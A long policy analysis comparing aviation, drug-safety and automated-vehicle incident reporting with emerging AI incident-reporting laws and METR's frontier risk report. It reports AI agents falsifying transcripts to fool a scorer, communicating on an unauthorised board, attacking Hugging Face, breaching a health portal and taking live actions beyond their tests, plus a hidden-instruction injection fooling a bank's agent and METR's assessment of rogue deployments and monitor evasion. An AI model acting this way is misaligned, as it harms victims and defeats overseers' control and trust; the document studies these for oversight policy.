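| Speed | Fast once the data is in and the board has approved the study | Often weeks or more, because the answer waits for the slowest partner |
| Privacy | Members trust one holder with detailed records | Detailed records normally stay where they are, though a small count can still identify someone |
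| Investigating a single event | Analysts can see the whole flight but can't ask the crew | The centre sees only totals, but the partner can find the patient's chart |
| Damage from a breach | A thief could take many companies' records at once, mostly without names | A thief gets one partner's records, possibly with names, but there are more places to defend |

Most delays now come from agreeing on the question, checking the data and getting permission, rather than from computing time. In 2008, by contrast, an FAA official was proud that analysts could search 5.4 million records in ten days (AeroSafety World, 2008). The FAA's alert about San Francisco came at least eight months after the crew's mistake, which was tolerable because the runway layout was fixed. The attack on Hugging Face was over in three days, too fast for either system to have stopped it. Partners could save time by approving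 some queries in advance and letting them run automatically.

A central pool's usefulness for investigating a single event depends on what the holder has removed from the data. To find out why one of the 25 takeoffs used so much runway, investigators would have to talk to the crew, but ASIAS deliberately makes the crew impossible to identify. In Sentinel, an insurer can still look up the patient. A central pool that kept all the identities would be better for investigators than either system, but it would also be more useful to thieves and lawyers. MITRE's protection is partly legal. The FAA says the airlines wanted a neutral site where the data would be safe from disclosure.

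Neither ASIAS nor Sentinel links records in the way an investigator would need to catch a fraudster who divides his work among three developers' models. Only one airline operates a given flight, so analysts using ASIAS never have to decide whether the same person caused an event at Delta and another at United. People who change insurers can be counted twice in Sentinel, but the system mostly tolerates this because a few duplicates among 50,000 patients hardly change a rate. In a fraud case that consists of three accounts, it matters a great deal whether they belong to the same person. Mathematical methods for comparing encrypted records might help, but aviation and medicine offer little experience of using them for this purpose.

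### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The most serious difference is that AI agents can falsify their own records, as some of the July agents did. An aircraft's sensors measure how fast it descends, and the pilot has no practical way to change the figure afterwards. Much of the missing flight data is due to ordinary problems, such as a broken sensor or a shortage of mechanics. In Sentinel, pharmacies and hospitals write the records. Patients may lie to their doctors about how much they drink, but they don't edit their files to hide a side effect from the FDA. An AI version of either system would therefore also need records that the agents can't tamper with.

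Aircraft are also much more standard than AI agents. Airlines buy most of their jets from a few manufacturers and fly the same type for decades, so a definition of an unstable approach can last for years. An AI developer may replace its model several times a year, so a rate measured in spring may describe a system that nobody uses by autumn. Each customer also adds its own harness and tools.

Commercial rivalry also makes pooling records harder for AI developers than for airlines. Airlines compete on routes and fares, and few passengers choose one by how steadily its planes descend. A crash at one airline may make people nervous about flying with any of them, so all airlines have a reason to help each other. AI developers share some of this interest, as the warnings passed through the Frontier Model Forum suggest. But they also compete on reliability, and a figure for how often an agent makes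 mistakes or exceeds its instructions is close to a measure of the product, which a rival's sales staff would want to have.

ASIAS protects each airline by showing it only its own figure and the combined one. This works with 45 airlines but would work less well with three developers because, as with the secret counts, each could subtract its own share from the combined figure and estimate how the other two were doing.

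Sentinel avoids this problem because the FDA can get records from insurers, who have little stake in whether dabigatran or warfarin causes more bleeding, without having to ask dabigatran's manufacturer. Asking AI developers to count their own models' failures is more like asking the manufacturer. Deployers are the closest equivalent to the insurers. They often use several developers' models, hold nearly the whole trace and generally want to know which models fail.

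So Sentinel may be the better model to start with. In the case of the importer's page, a coordinating centre could send 30 banks a program that counts the new clients approved after an agent read the page's hidden instruction. If three banks reported one case each, one reported four and the other 26 reported none, the centre would learn that the trick had worked seven times, at four banks, without seeing any client's name. Each of the four could then review its own cases. The banks could use different software, because each could translate a copy of its records into the common tables, as the insurers do. But they would need to have stored the text of the pages their agents read, which OpenTelemetry doesn't record by default.

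This would not cover people who use a model directly, such as the fraudster, because only the developers, and no disinterested deployer, have their records. A body like MITRE, with its rules against punishment, would be more relevant in those cases.

Somebody would also have to pay for it. The FAA funds ASIAS and NASA's reporting system, and the FDA funds Sentinel. Both agencies also had long-standing authority over their industries, so the FAA could credibly promise not to punish airlines for what they reported voluntarily. A government can also require companies to report, as the US road-safety regulator has done since 2021 for crashes involving automated vehicles.

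## Crash reports from automated vehicles: a regulator's record and its gaps

The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigates vehicle defects and can seek recalls. Automated vehicles are a fair comparison for fleets of AI agents because software controls them, competing companies make them, and each company sees only its own vehicles' data. But these companies must all report crashes to NHTSA. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles.

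### What companies have to report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 to 108 companies, including car makers, software firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

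The order covers two kinds of system. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay alert throughout. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't omit a crash because the software switched off two seconds before it. A robotaxi that swerves and makes another car hit a wall also counts as involved, even if it touches nothing.

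| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs a tow | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle in the crash | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

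The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the vehicle, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report the crash even if it hasn't checked the claim. If it later learns something materially different about a serious crash, it must send an update by the middle of the following month. Earlier versions of the requirement allowed only one day for the worst crashes and, after an amendment described by Walters and Watkins (2023), five days for some less serious ones.

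A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

These reports are short. In NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency estimates that about 110 companies will make 9,574 submissions a year, each taking about two hours. NHTSA uses these summaries to decide which crashes to investigate, and can then demand detailed data from the company, all without storing the telemetry of every car. A body that monitored AI agents this way would hold much less data for a thief or a litigant to obtain than one with a pooled store of traces.

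The order has remained in force despite some opposition. In late 2024, Donald Trump's transition team recommended repealing it, according to Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, citing Reuters. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supported a three-year extension. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation.

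The regulator also declined to require reports of near misses, because of the extra work for companies. A robotaxi that runs a red light without hitting anything therefore need not appear in the record. NASA's reporting system for pilots exists largely to collect such events.

### What the public can read

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with the company's name, the vehicle's model, the road conditions and a narrative of the crash. It removes personal information, including the exact day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

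Companies can ask to keep only three things confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the crash narrative. They must justify each request and mark the exact words they want withheld from the narrative. NHTSA refuses to treat the other fields as confidential because similar facts are widely available from the police and in public crash databases.

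Only NHTSA receives the information a company withholds from the public, and even state transport departments get the redacted version. The three fields are also among the most useful to outside researchers. Without the narrative and the software version, it is hard to tell what a fault was or whether an update fixed it.

### How the safer company can look worse

By late 2024 Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes in NHTSA's data, according to Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more crash data in real time. Either difference could raise Tesla's crash count even if its cars were no more dangerous.

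NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page that accompanies the data, warns of two gaps in the data. The first is that manufacturers may not learn of every crash. Some cars send them data almost immediately after a crash, but others don't. Because most Level 2 cars are privately owned, the manufacturer may then hear nothing unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. The second is that companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

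Suppose two car makers, Alder and Birch, sell cars with Level 2 systems. Alder's cars send crash data home, while Birch relies mainly on complaints. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 200 million | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes that happened | 200 | 200 |
| True rate per million miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Share of crashes the company learns about | 95% | 30% |
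| Crashes in the public record | 190 | 60 |
| Recorded rate per million miles | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Birch's system crashes twice as often per mile as Alder's, but Alder has more than three times as many crashes in the record. Even after dividing by mileage to correct for Alder's larger fleet, Alder's recorded crash rate is 58% higher than Birch's. If Birch installed Alder's data link, its recorded crashes would rise from 60 to 190 with no change in safety, so it has a reason not to install one. The order doesn't remove that incentive, because it requires companies to report what they learn but not to gather further details.

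A second source can show how much Birch is missing. Suppose police records list 50 crashes involving Birch's system, and Birch reported 15 of them. That suggests Birch learns of about 30% of its crashes, so its 60 reports would imply a true number of about 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. METR did something similar when it drew messages from the agents' board and checked how many it could find in OpenAI's transcripts. The calculation assumes that Birch is no more likely to learn of a crash known to the police than of any other. But the police and Birch probably both learn of serious crashes, so the estimate would be too low. The police also may not know whether the system was on.

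Even two companies with identical data links can't be compared without mileage, though mileage alone wouldn't make the companies comparable. Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect it. The agency replied that the order is an early-warning system rather than a way to score companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is reasonable for finding defects, since one strange crash may reveal a fault, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to know which system is safer.

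Differences in definitions also make the record harder to interpret. Companies must report a crash in which a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, but not one in which a Level 2 car does the same. Some companies have also described automated driving systems as Level 2, or Level 2 systems as automated driving systems. A fall in reported minor robotaxi crashes after June 2025 might only reflect the new $1,000 reporting threshold.

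One crash can also produce several reports. The car maker, the software supplier and the operator might each send one, followed by updates. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a common label, but the labeling can fail when a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

Since an amendment in June 2025, one company's report on a crash has usually been enough, unless another company has different information. This reduces duplicates but gives NHTSA fewer independent accounts to compare. The amendment also ended the requirement to file a monthly report when there was nothing new. If a company now sends nothing, it may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them.

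### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She was seriously injured.

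A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. Staff described the crash to NHTSA on a video call but didn't mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but that part failed to play. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video later that day, then filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form specifically asked for a description of what happened after the crash. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise left it out again in its ten-day report on 11 October and first included it on 3 November.

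California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also met Cruise on 3 October. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another agency. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) that the other agency was NHTSA. The DMV received the longer video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October.

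Cruise's law firm gave a different account of the meetings after interviewing 88 people and reviewing more than 200,000 documents. It found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for officials, intending to let the "video speak for itself". It blamed poor leadership and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but it still criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune, 2024).

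Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors suspended the case for three years under an agreement described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The firm's finding mostly concerned the meetings, while the charge concerned the written report, so the two don't directly contradict each other. But anyone who read only the investigation Cruise had paid for would have formed a milder view of its conduct.

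| Authority | Penalty in 2024 |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting |
| US Justice Department, November | $500,000 and annual reports on a compliance programme |

Claims Journal (2024) reports that the Commission (CPUC) fined Cruise the maximum amount, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, according to a CPUC ruling. The three fines totalled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permit probably hurt Cruise more, because it stopped the company's commercial driverless service in California. By the end of 2024, Cruise was closing its robotaxi programme.

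The investigation also led Cruise to review its older reports and add missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Nobody outside the company appears to have noticed those gaps before, so NHTSA probably caught the San Francisco omission because it had the video and the crash was already in the news.

### Which of these checks exist for AI

Four things would make companies' reports about AI easier to trust, and automated vehicles have most of them.

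| Check | Automated vehicles | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data, meaning how much the system was used | Not in the order, but NHTSA can demand it | Developers and deployers have it, but no regulator appears to collect it routinely |
| A duty to correct reports | Yes, for serious crashes | Patchy; SAFE's draft would require an update on repairs |
| Penalties for omission | Yes | In some new laws, for the largest developers |
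| A second source | Police, news reports, complaints and sometimes video | Sometimes an affected company's logs or an outside investigator |

Exposure data for AI would need a unit to replace the mile. Developers could count tasks, but some tasks are much riskier than others. NHTSA dealt with a similar problem in its settlement with Cruise by requiring the company to report its mileage for each postal district and whether a safety driver was on board. AI developers could similarly break down their agents' tasks by the tools and permissions involved. They would also need to say how they look for failures, because a developer that reads its agents' reasoning will find more misbehaviour than one that doesn't, just as Alder finds more crashes than Birch.

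NHTSA fined Cruise for an incomplete report, not for the crash. A regulator can therefore penalize omissions and still keep a promise like aviation's not to punish pilots who report their mistakes. An AI regulator could go easy on a developer that promptly reports an escaped agent and fine one that leaves out what the agent did. Developers would still have reason to fear reporting honestly if the regulator, like NHTSA, also used the reports to look for defects that could lead to a recall.

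A second source is harder to find for AI incidents. A car crash usually leaves damage, and often a witness or a police report. When the importer's hidden text fools the bank's agent, the approval looks ordinary, and the bank may never learn that anything went wrong. In July, Hugging Face had logs of the attack, but nobody was routinely comparing such logs with developers' reports.

NHTSA has declined to require independent verification of crash reports, partly because verification would delay them. Instead, it checks police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies did not report, and investigates some cases further. This is a sensible compromise when the main danger is that people at the company leave something out, as they did at Cruise, where the cameras had accurately recorded the car dragging a pedestrian. It would work less well for AI agents that can falsify their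 own transcripts. An AI regulator would first need a law requiring developers to report, and would also need routine access to some records from outside the developer, such as a sample of logs from deployers and tool providers.

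## Incident-reporting laws: what governments receive

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring frontier developers, which train the most capable models, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. After the attack on Hugging Face, Californian officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified EU authorities.

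| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury after a model is stolen or escapes control; a catastrophe; some kinds of deception by a model | The same definition | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
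| Internal use and testing | Yes, except deception in a test designed to provoke it | As in California | Doubtful for a model not yet on the market |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
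| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Broadly similar | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| What other developers learn | Anonymous totals once a year, from 2027 | Whatever the office puts in its annual reports | Nothing routinely |

A report to California needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. Developers that sign the EU's code commit to reporting much more, including the chain of events and the root cause. They also commit to sending updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. OpenAI has signed the code, but Meta refused.

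These duties apply to developers. The bank wouldn't have to report that its agent had followed a hidden instruction, and nobody would have to report the fraudster who divided his work among three models. So even if a government received every report these laws require, it would learn little about how agents ordinarily behave.

### The July attack under each law

Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face caused no such harm.

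The remaining category is deception. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't publicly known whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some had falsified their transcripts. But they did so to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer isn't one of the developer's controls. The exception for tests probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym measures hacking rather than deception. The risk of catastrophe is the hardest condition to meet, since the attack did limited damage, far short of killing 50 people.

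California's conclusion, reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), is therefore a fair reading of the law, and also a good reason to change the law. As Arnold and Llerena say, a company often can't tell whether an event involved deception or a higher risk until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to supply that information.

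In the EU, the attack seems to fit the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act didn't cover most of the attack, but it notified the authorities anyway.

If the attack had been reportable under all three laws, and each deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, New York would have had a report by 23 July, the EU by 25 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, and the technical reports published in August gave far more detail than California's form would have produced. The laws would have added little because the victim had already disclosed the attack and the developer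 was willing to discuss it. They should matter more when a developer would prefer not to disclose an incident.

### Deadlines that start too late

A case in Australia is a better test of timing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The case concerned Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Reportedly, the access occurred in June, OpenAI discovered it in August, and the company notified the Australian government on 10 September.

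OpenAI took 10 to 40 days to give notice, depending on which day in August it discovered the breach. That would miss New York's deadline and the EU's five-day limit, and it would meet California's deadline only if OpenAI discovered the breach on or after 26 August. These deadlines are useful only for comparison because, unlike SAFE's draft, none of these incident rules requires a developer to tell the victim, let alone a foreign government.

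At least a month passed before the discovery, and no reporting deadline covers that period. Anthropic had a similar delay after a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic could have met California's deadline and still left the police with the false tip for about two months.

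A duty to look for incidents would help more than a shorter deadline. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The amendment would cover the search for Hugging Face credentials, but it might not cover the agents' message board in May and June, when the trouble was mostly inside OpenAI. OpenAI would find the duty easier to meet than a small rival would, because it has already promised to monitor much of this activity.

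### Near misses, or too many reports?

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published a brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that lawmakers:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
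4. Require more reliable ways of establishing whose agent did something.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, to encourage candid and early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

A duty to report near misses would have made the most difference in July. A regulator that heard about the message board in June could have asked why the test was still running. But as with SAFE's draft, staff might not have reported the discovery if they didn't think it was serious. The duty would therefore have had to name the event, such as agents communicating through an unauthorised channel, rather than rely on staff's judgement.

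The Frontier Model Forum prefers voluntary reports of near misses, partly because it fears that a broad duty to report would bury the important ones. It adds that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, which makes their reports hard to compare. It also warns that a government able to receive reports may still be unable to respond to them.

The worry about noise is justified if the rule is badly written. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, and a duty to report every agent that exceeded its permissions could have produced 1,200 reports about one flaw, where a duty to file one report per cause would have produced a single report. Enough analysts can also handle a large number of reports, as NASA's system for pilots shows. But the US government's AI testing centre has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff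 at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Broadband Breakfast. The Forum therefore has a strong point about capacity, but it supports hiring analysts as much as limiting reports.

Arnold and Llerena propose a sensible compromise. Developers would file a light report for a wide range of events, but the most demanding disclosures would still be required only for a narrow set. Developers could send many of the less urgent reports in periodic batches. In an emergency, they could give a simple notice and explain the details after dealing with the problem. This answers most of the Forum's objections, including its complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports.

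A legal duty to report incidents could make companies share less with each other. If a developer had to file a report whenever it heard about a jailbreak of a rival's model, its lawyers might prefer that it not receive such information. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the duty on what a developer finds in its own systems, regardless of what it has learned from others.

Better attribution would have helped Hugging Face find out sooner whose agents had attacked it. Since escaped agents may not carry identifiers, the rule would also need to cover network addresses and account records.

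A preservation rule has to apply before anyone knows there has been an incident. With 30-day retention, for example, a developer would have deleted its June traces before it discovered the Australian breach. But a single rule that covers both a developer's own tests and its customers' conversations would probably keep too few test records or too many conversations.

The case for a safe harbour is that writing a candid report exposes a company to legal risk. As Hoefer points out, the report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. One solution would be to protect the report but not the facts in it, so that a victim could still sue using the underlying logs. Victims would lose a convenient summary and might have to fight for the logs. That seems reasonable if the protection produces reports that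 companies would otherwise not write, though so far there is no evidence from AI that it would.

The last recommendation comes closest to solving the problem of separate records. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require developers to share lessons routinely. California's annual totals won't spread those lessons either, because another developer couldn't learn from "one incident of deception" that it should check its package store.

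### What happened to Emil Michael's task

The US federal government has no comparable law, but it began to build a reporting system in October 2026. On 4 October, President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Later that week, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load.

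The force responded that developers had to disclose and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. It named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to set up reporting mechanisms (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

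The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents during training and evaluation. Its central idea, as Hoefer describes it, is a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the developer is affected. A near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The guidance recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and strengthen their controls before restarting. It also sets up channels for reporting to the three agencies.

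The attack on Hugging Face easily fits this definition, and the message board that preceded it probably does too. The importer's page doesn't, because control incidents exclude actions caused mainly by an attacker's instructions. The United States therefore has a broad definition that isn't binding on anyone, while the state laws that bind the largest developers use definitions too narrow to cover the attack.

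Michael had not finished his task by early December. On 17 October, Clayton said the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, a week after the force had called it an obligation, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). On 12 November, Michael reported "progress" on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December, officials met six companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and agreed dates for them to hire auditors and set up internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no reporting protocol among the results. The force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due around the beginning of February 2027 if the period started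 on 4 October.

Accounts differ on whether developers will get any legal protection. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story, reports that officials at the November meeting urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. CNA's account, which concerns operators of critical infrastructure, fits Geller's better. If Geller and CNA are right, the relief would protect a company in Hugging Face's position but wouldn't be the safe harbour for developers that GovAI proposes.

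### When the holder is a government

A government can compel companies to report, preserve their records and answer questions afterwards. Legislators can also protect companies from lawsuits, which SAFE's organisers can't do. No industry exchange could insist on verifying companies' safety claims itself. Government officials are looking for ways to do so, according to Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

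Legal protection can also lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act was due to expire again in December, CNA reported in November.

It matters which part of a government receives the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, distinguishes systems run by regulators from those run by other agencies. To encourage candour, American aviation sends pilots' reports to NASA rather than to the FAA, its regulator. The American plans for AI lean towards security agencies instead. Clayton oversees the intelligence services, Michael works at the Pentagon, and the NSA would be among the agencies receiving voluntary reports.

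*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for giving security agencies a role in incident reporting. These agencies can handle classified information and may already know about an attacker. The proposal compares frontier AI to civilian nuclear power and aviation, as fields that pose extreme risks to national security, and would make reporting mandatory after deployment. It would not have covered the July attack, because it focuses on deployed systems and OpenAI's agents were in a test.

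The same agencies could use these records for surveillance. A short incident summary may contain no customer data, but an official who asks for the trace behind it could receive prompts, names and passwords. The NSA also gathers intelligence abroad, so a foreign hospital that uses an American model might reasonably worry about where its traces would go. A report explaining how an agent broke into a network would help defenders protect it, but could also help an intelligence agency break into similar networks.

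Secrecy can also prevent anyone from learning from the reports. The US testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't check its current work. It also has no permanent leader, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could mute findings that embarrass the industry, while others think a closer connection could bring the centre more money and attention.

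Governments may be unable to share what they receive, even when they want to. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials can pass on from developers' assessments of their internal use of models. A warning could therefore stay in an Illinois agency with no means of acting on it. The EU's rules are more flexible, since Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. The United States could learn about its own developers through such an agreement, including information they had reported only to the EU.

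### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" with China for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the next exchange in the dialogue was due by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using it or what information they would exchange.

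The channel doesn't seem to have opened by mid-November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries were establishing it so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. The source for his remarks is Sputnik, a Russian state outlet (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), but EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also describes the channel as still in development on 12 November. Bessent said the dialogue had begun, though there was no public confirmation that the planned November exchange had taken place.

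Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold would be better for catching problems early, but it would require each government to tell its main rival about embarrassing failures that had done little harm.

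Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Michael's unfinished task therefore also matters for the channel, because the White House can't warn Beijing about an escaped agent unless the developer has told it.

A government might not believe even a prompt warning from another government. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital and the US government said it was an accident, China would have to consider that the US would say the same about a deliberate attack. The agent's trace might show whether it was an accident, but it could also show China how the model worked and what it could do. The two governments could more safely exchange threat indicators, such as the addresses and accounts the agent had used. These would help the hospital shut the agent out, but China would still have to decide whether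 to believe the explanation.

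## Outside investigators: METR's risk report and embedded evaluators

A developer's account of its own agents is easier to believe if someone outside the company has read the records behind it. In early 2026, a few months before METR investigated the July attack, four rival developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let it test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how their own staff used those models. METR published the results in May as its first Frontier Risk Report.

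The report covers agents that might deliberately cause harm inside the company that made them, for instance while writing code or running experiments for its staff. It doesn't cover the bank's agent or anything else customers do with the models.

### What the companies gave METR

METR could read the models' reasoning text as well as their answers, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which relays METR's announcement. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public report.

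METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence behind the findings. METR produced some of it and took the rest from the companies.

| Question | METR's own evidence | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems | How their staff use agents |
| Do the agents misbehave? | Cheating in METR's tests | Incidents they had published or told METR about privately |
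| Does the reasoning text show what an agent is doing? | Tests without reasoning text; experiments on misleading reasoning | Facts about the models' architecture; statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible |
| Would monitoring catch an agent? | One researcher's attempt to defeat Anthropic's monitors | Descriptions of their monitoring |

The companies' contributions are harder to check because a company can describe its monitoring honestly and still leave out the incidents its monitoring missed. The statements about training matter because an outsider can't tell from the reasoning text alone whether the developer trained the model to sound reassuring.

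METR's own tests make those statements less important. If a model does much worse on hard problems when it can't write out its reasoning, it would probably also have to write out the plan for a difficult attack. According to METR, the architecture of each company's most capable model kept it from reasoning at length without writing the reasoning down. METR therefore thought monitoring the reasoning was likely to work. The July agents' frank reasoning supports this.

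### Could an agent go rogue unnoticed?

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. But it concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or keep it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

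The agents were strongest at work that is easy to verify. For example, they could recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code, a task that would take a person weeks. They were noticeably weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

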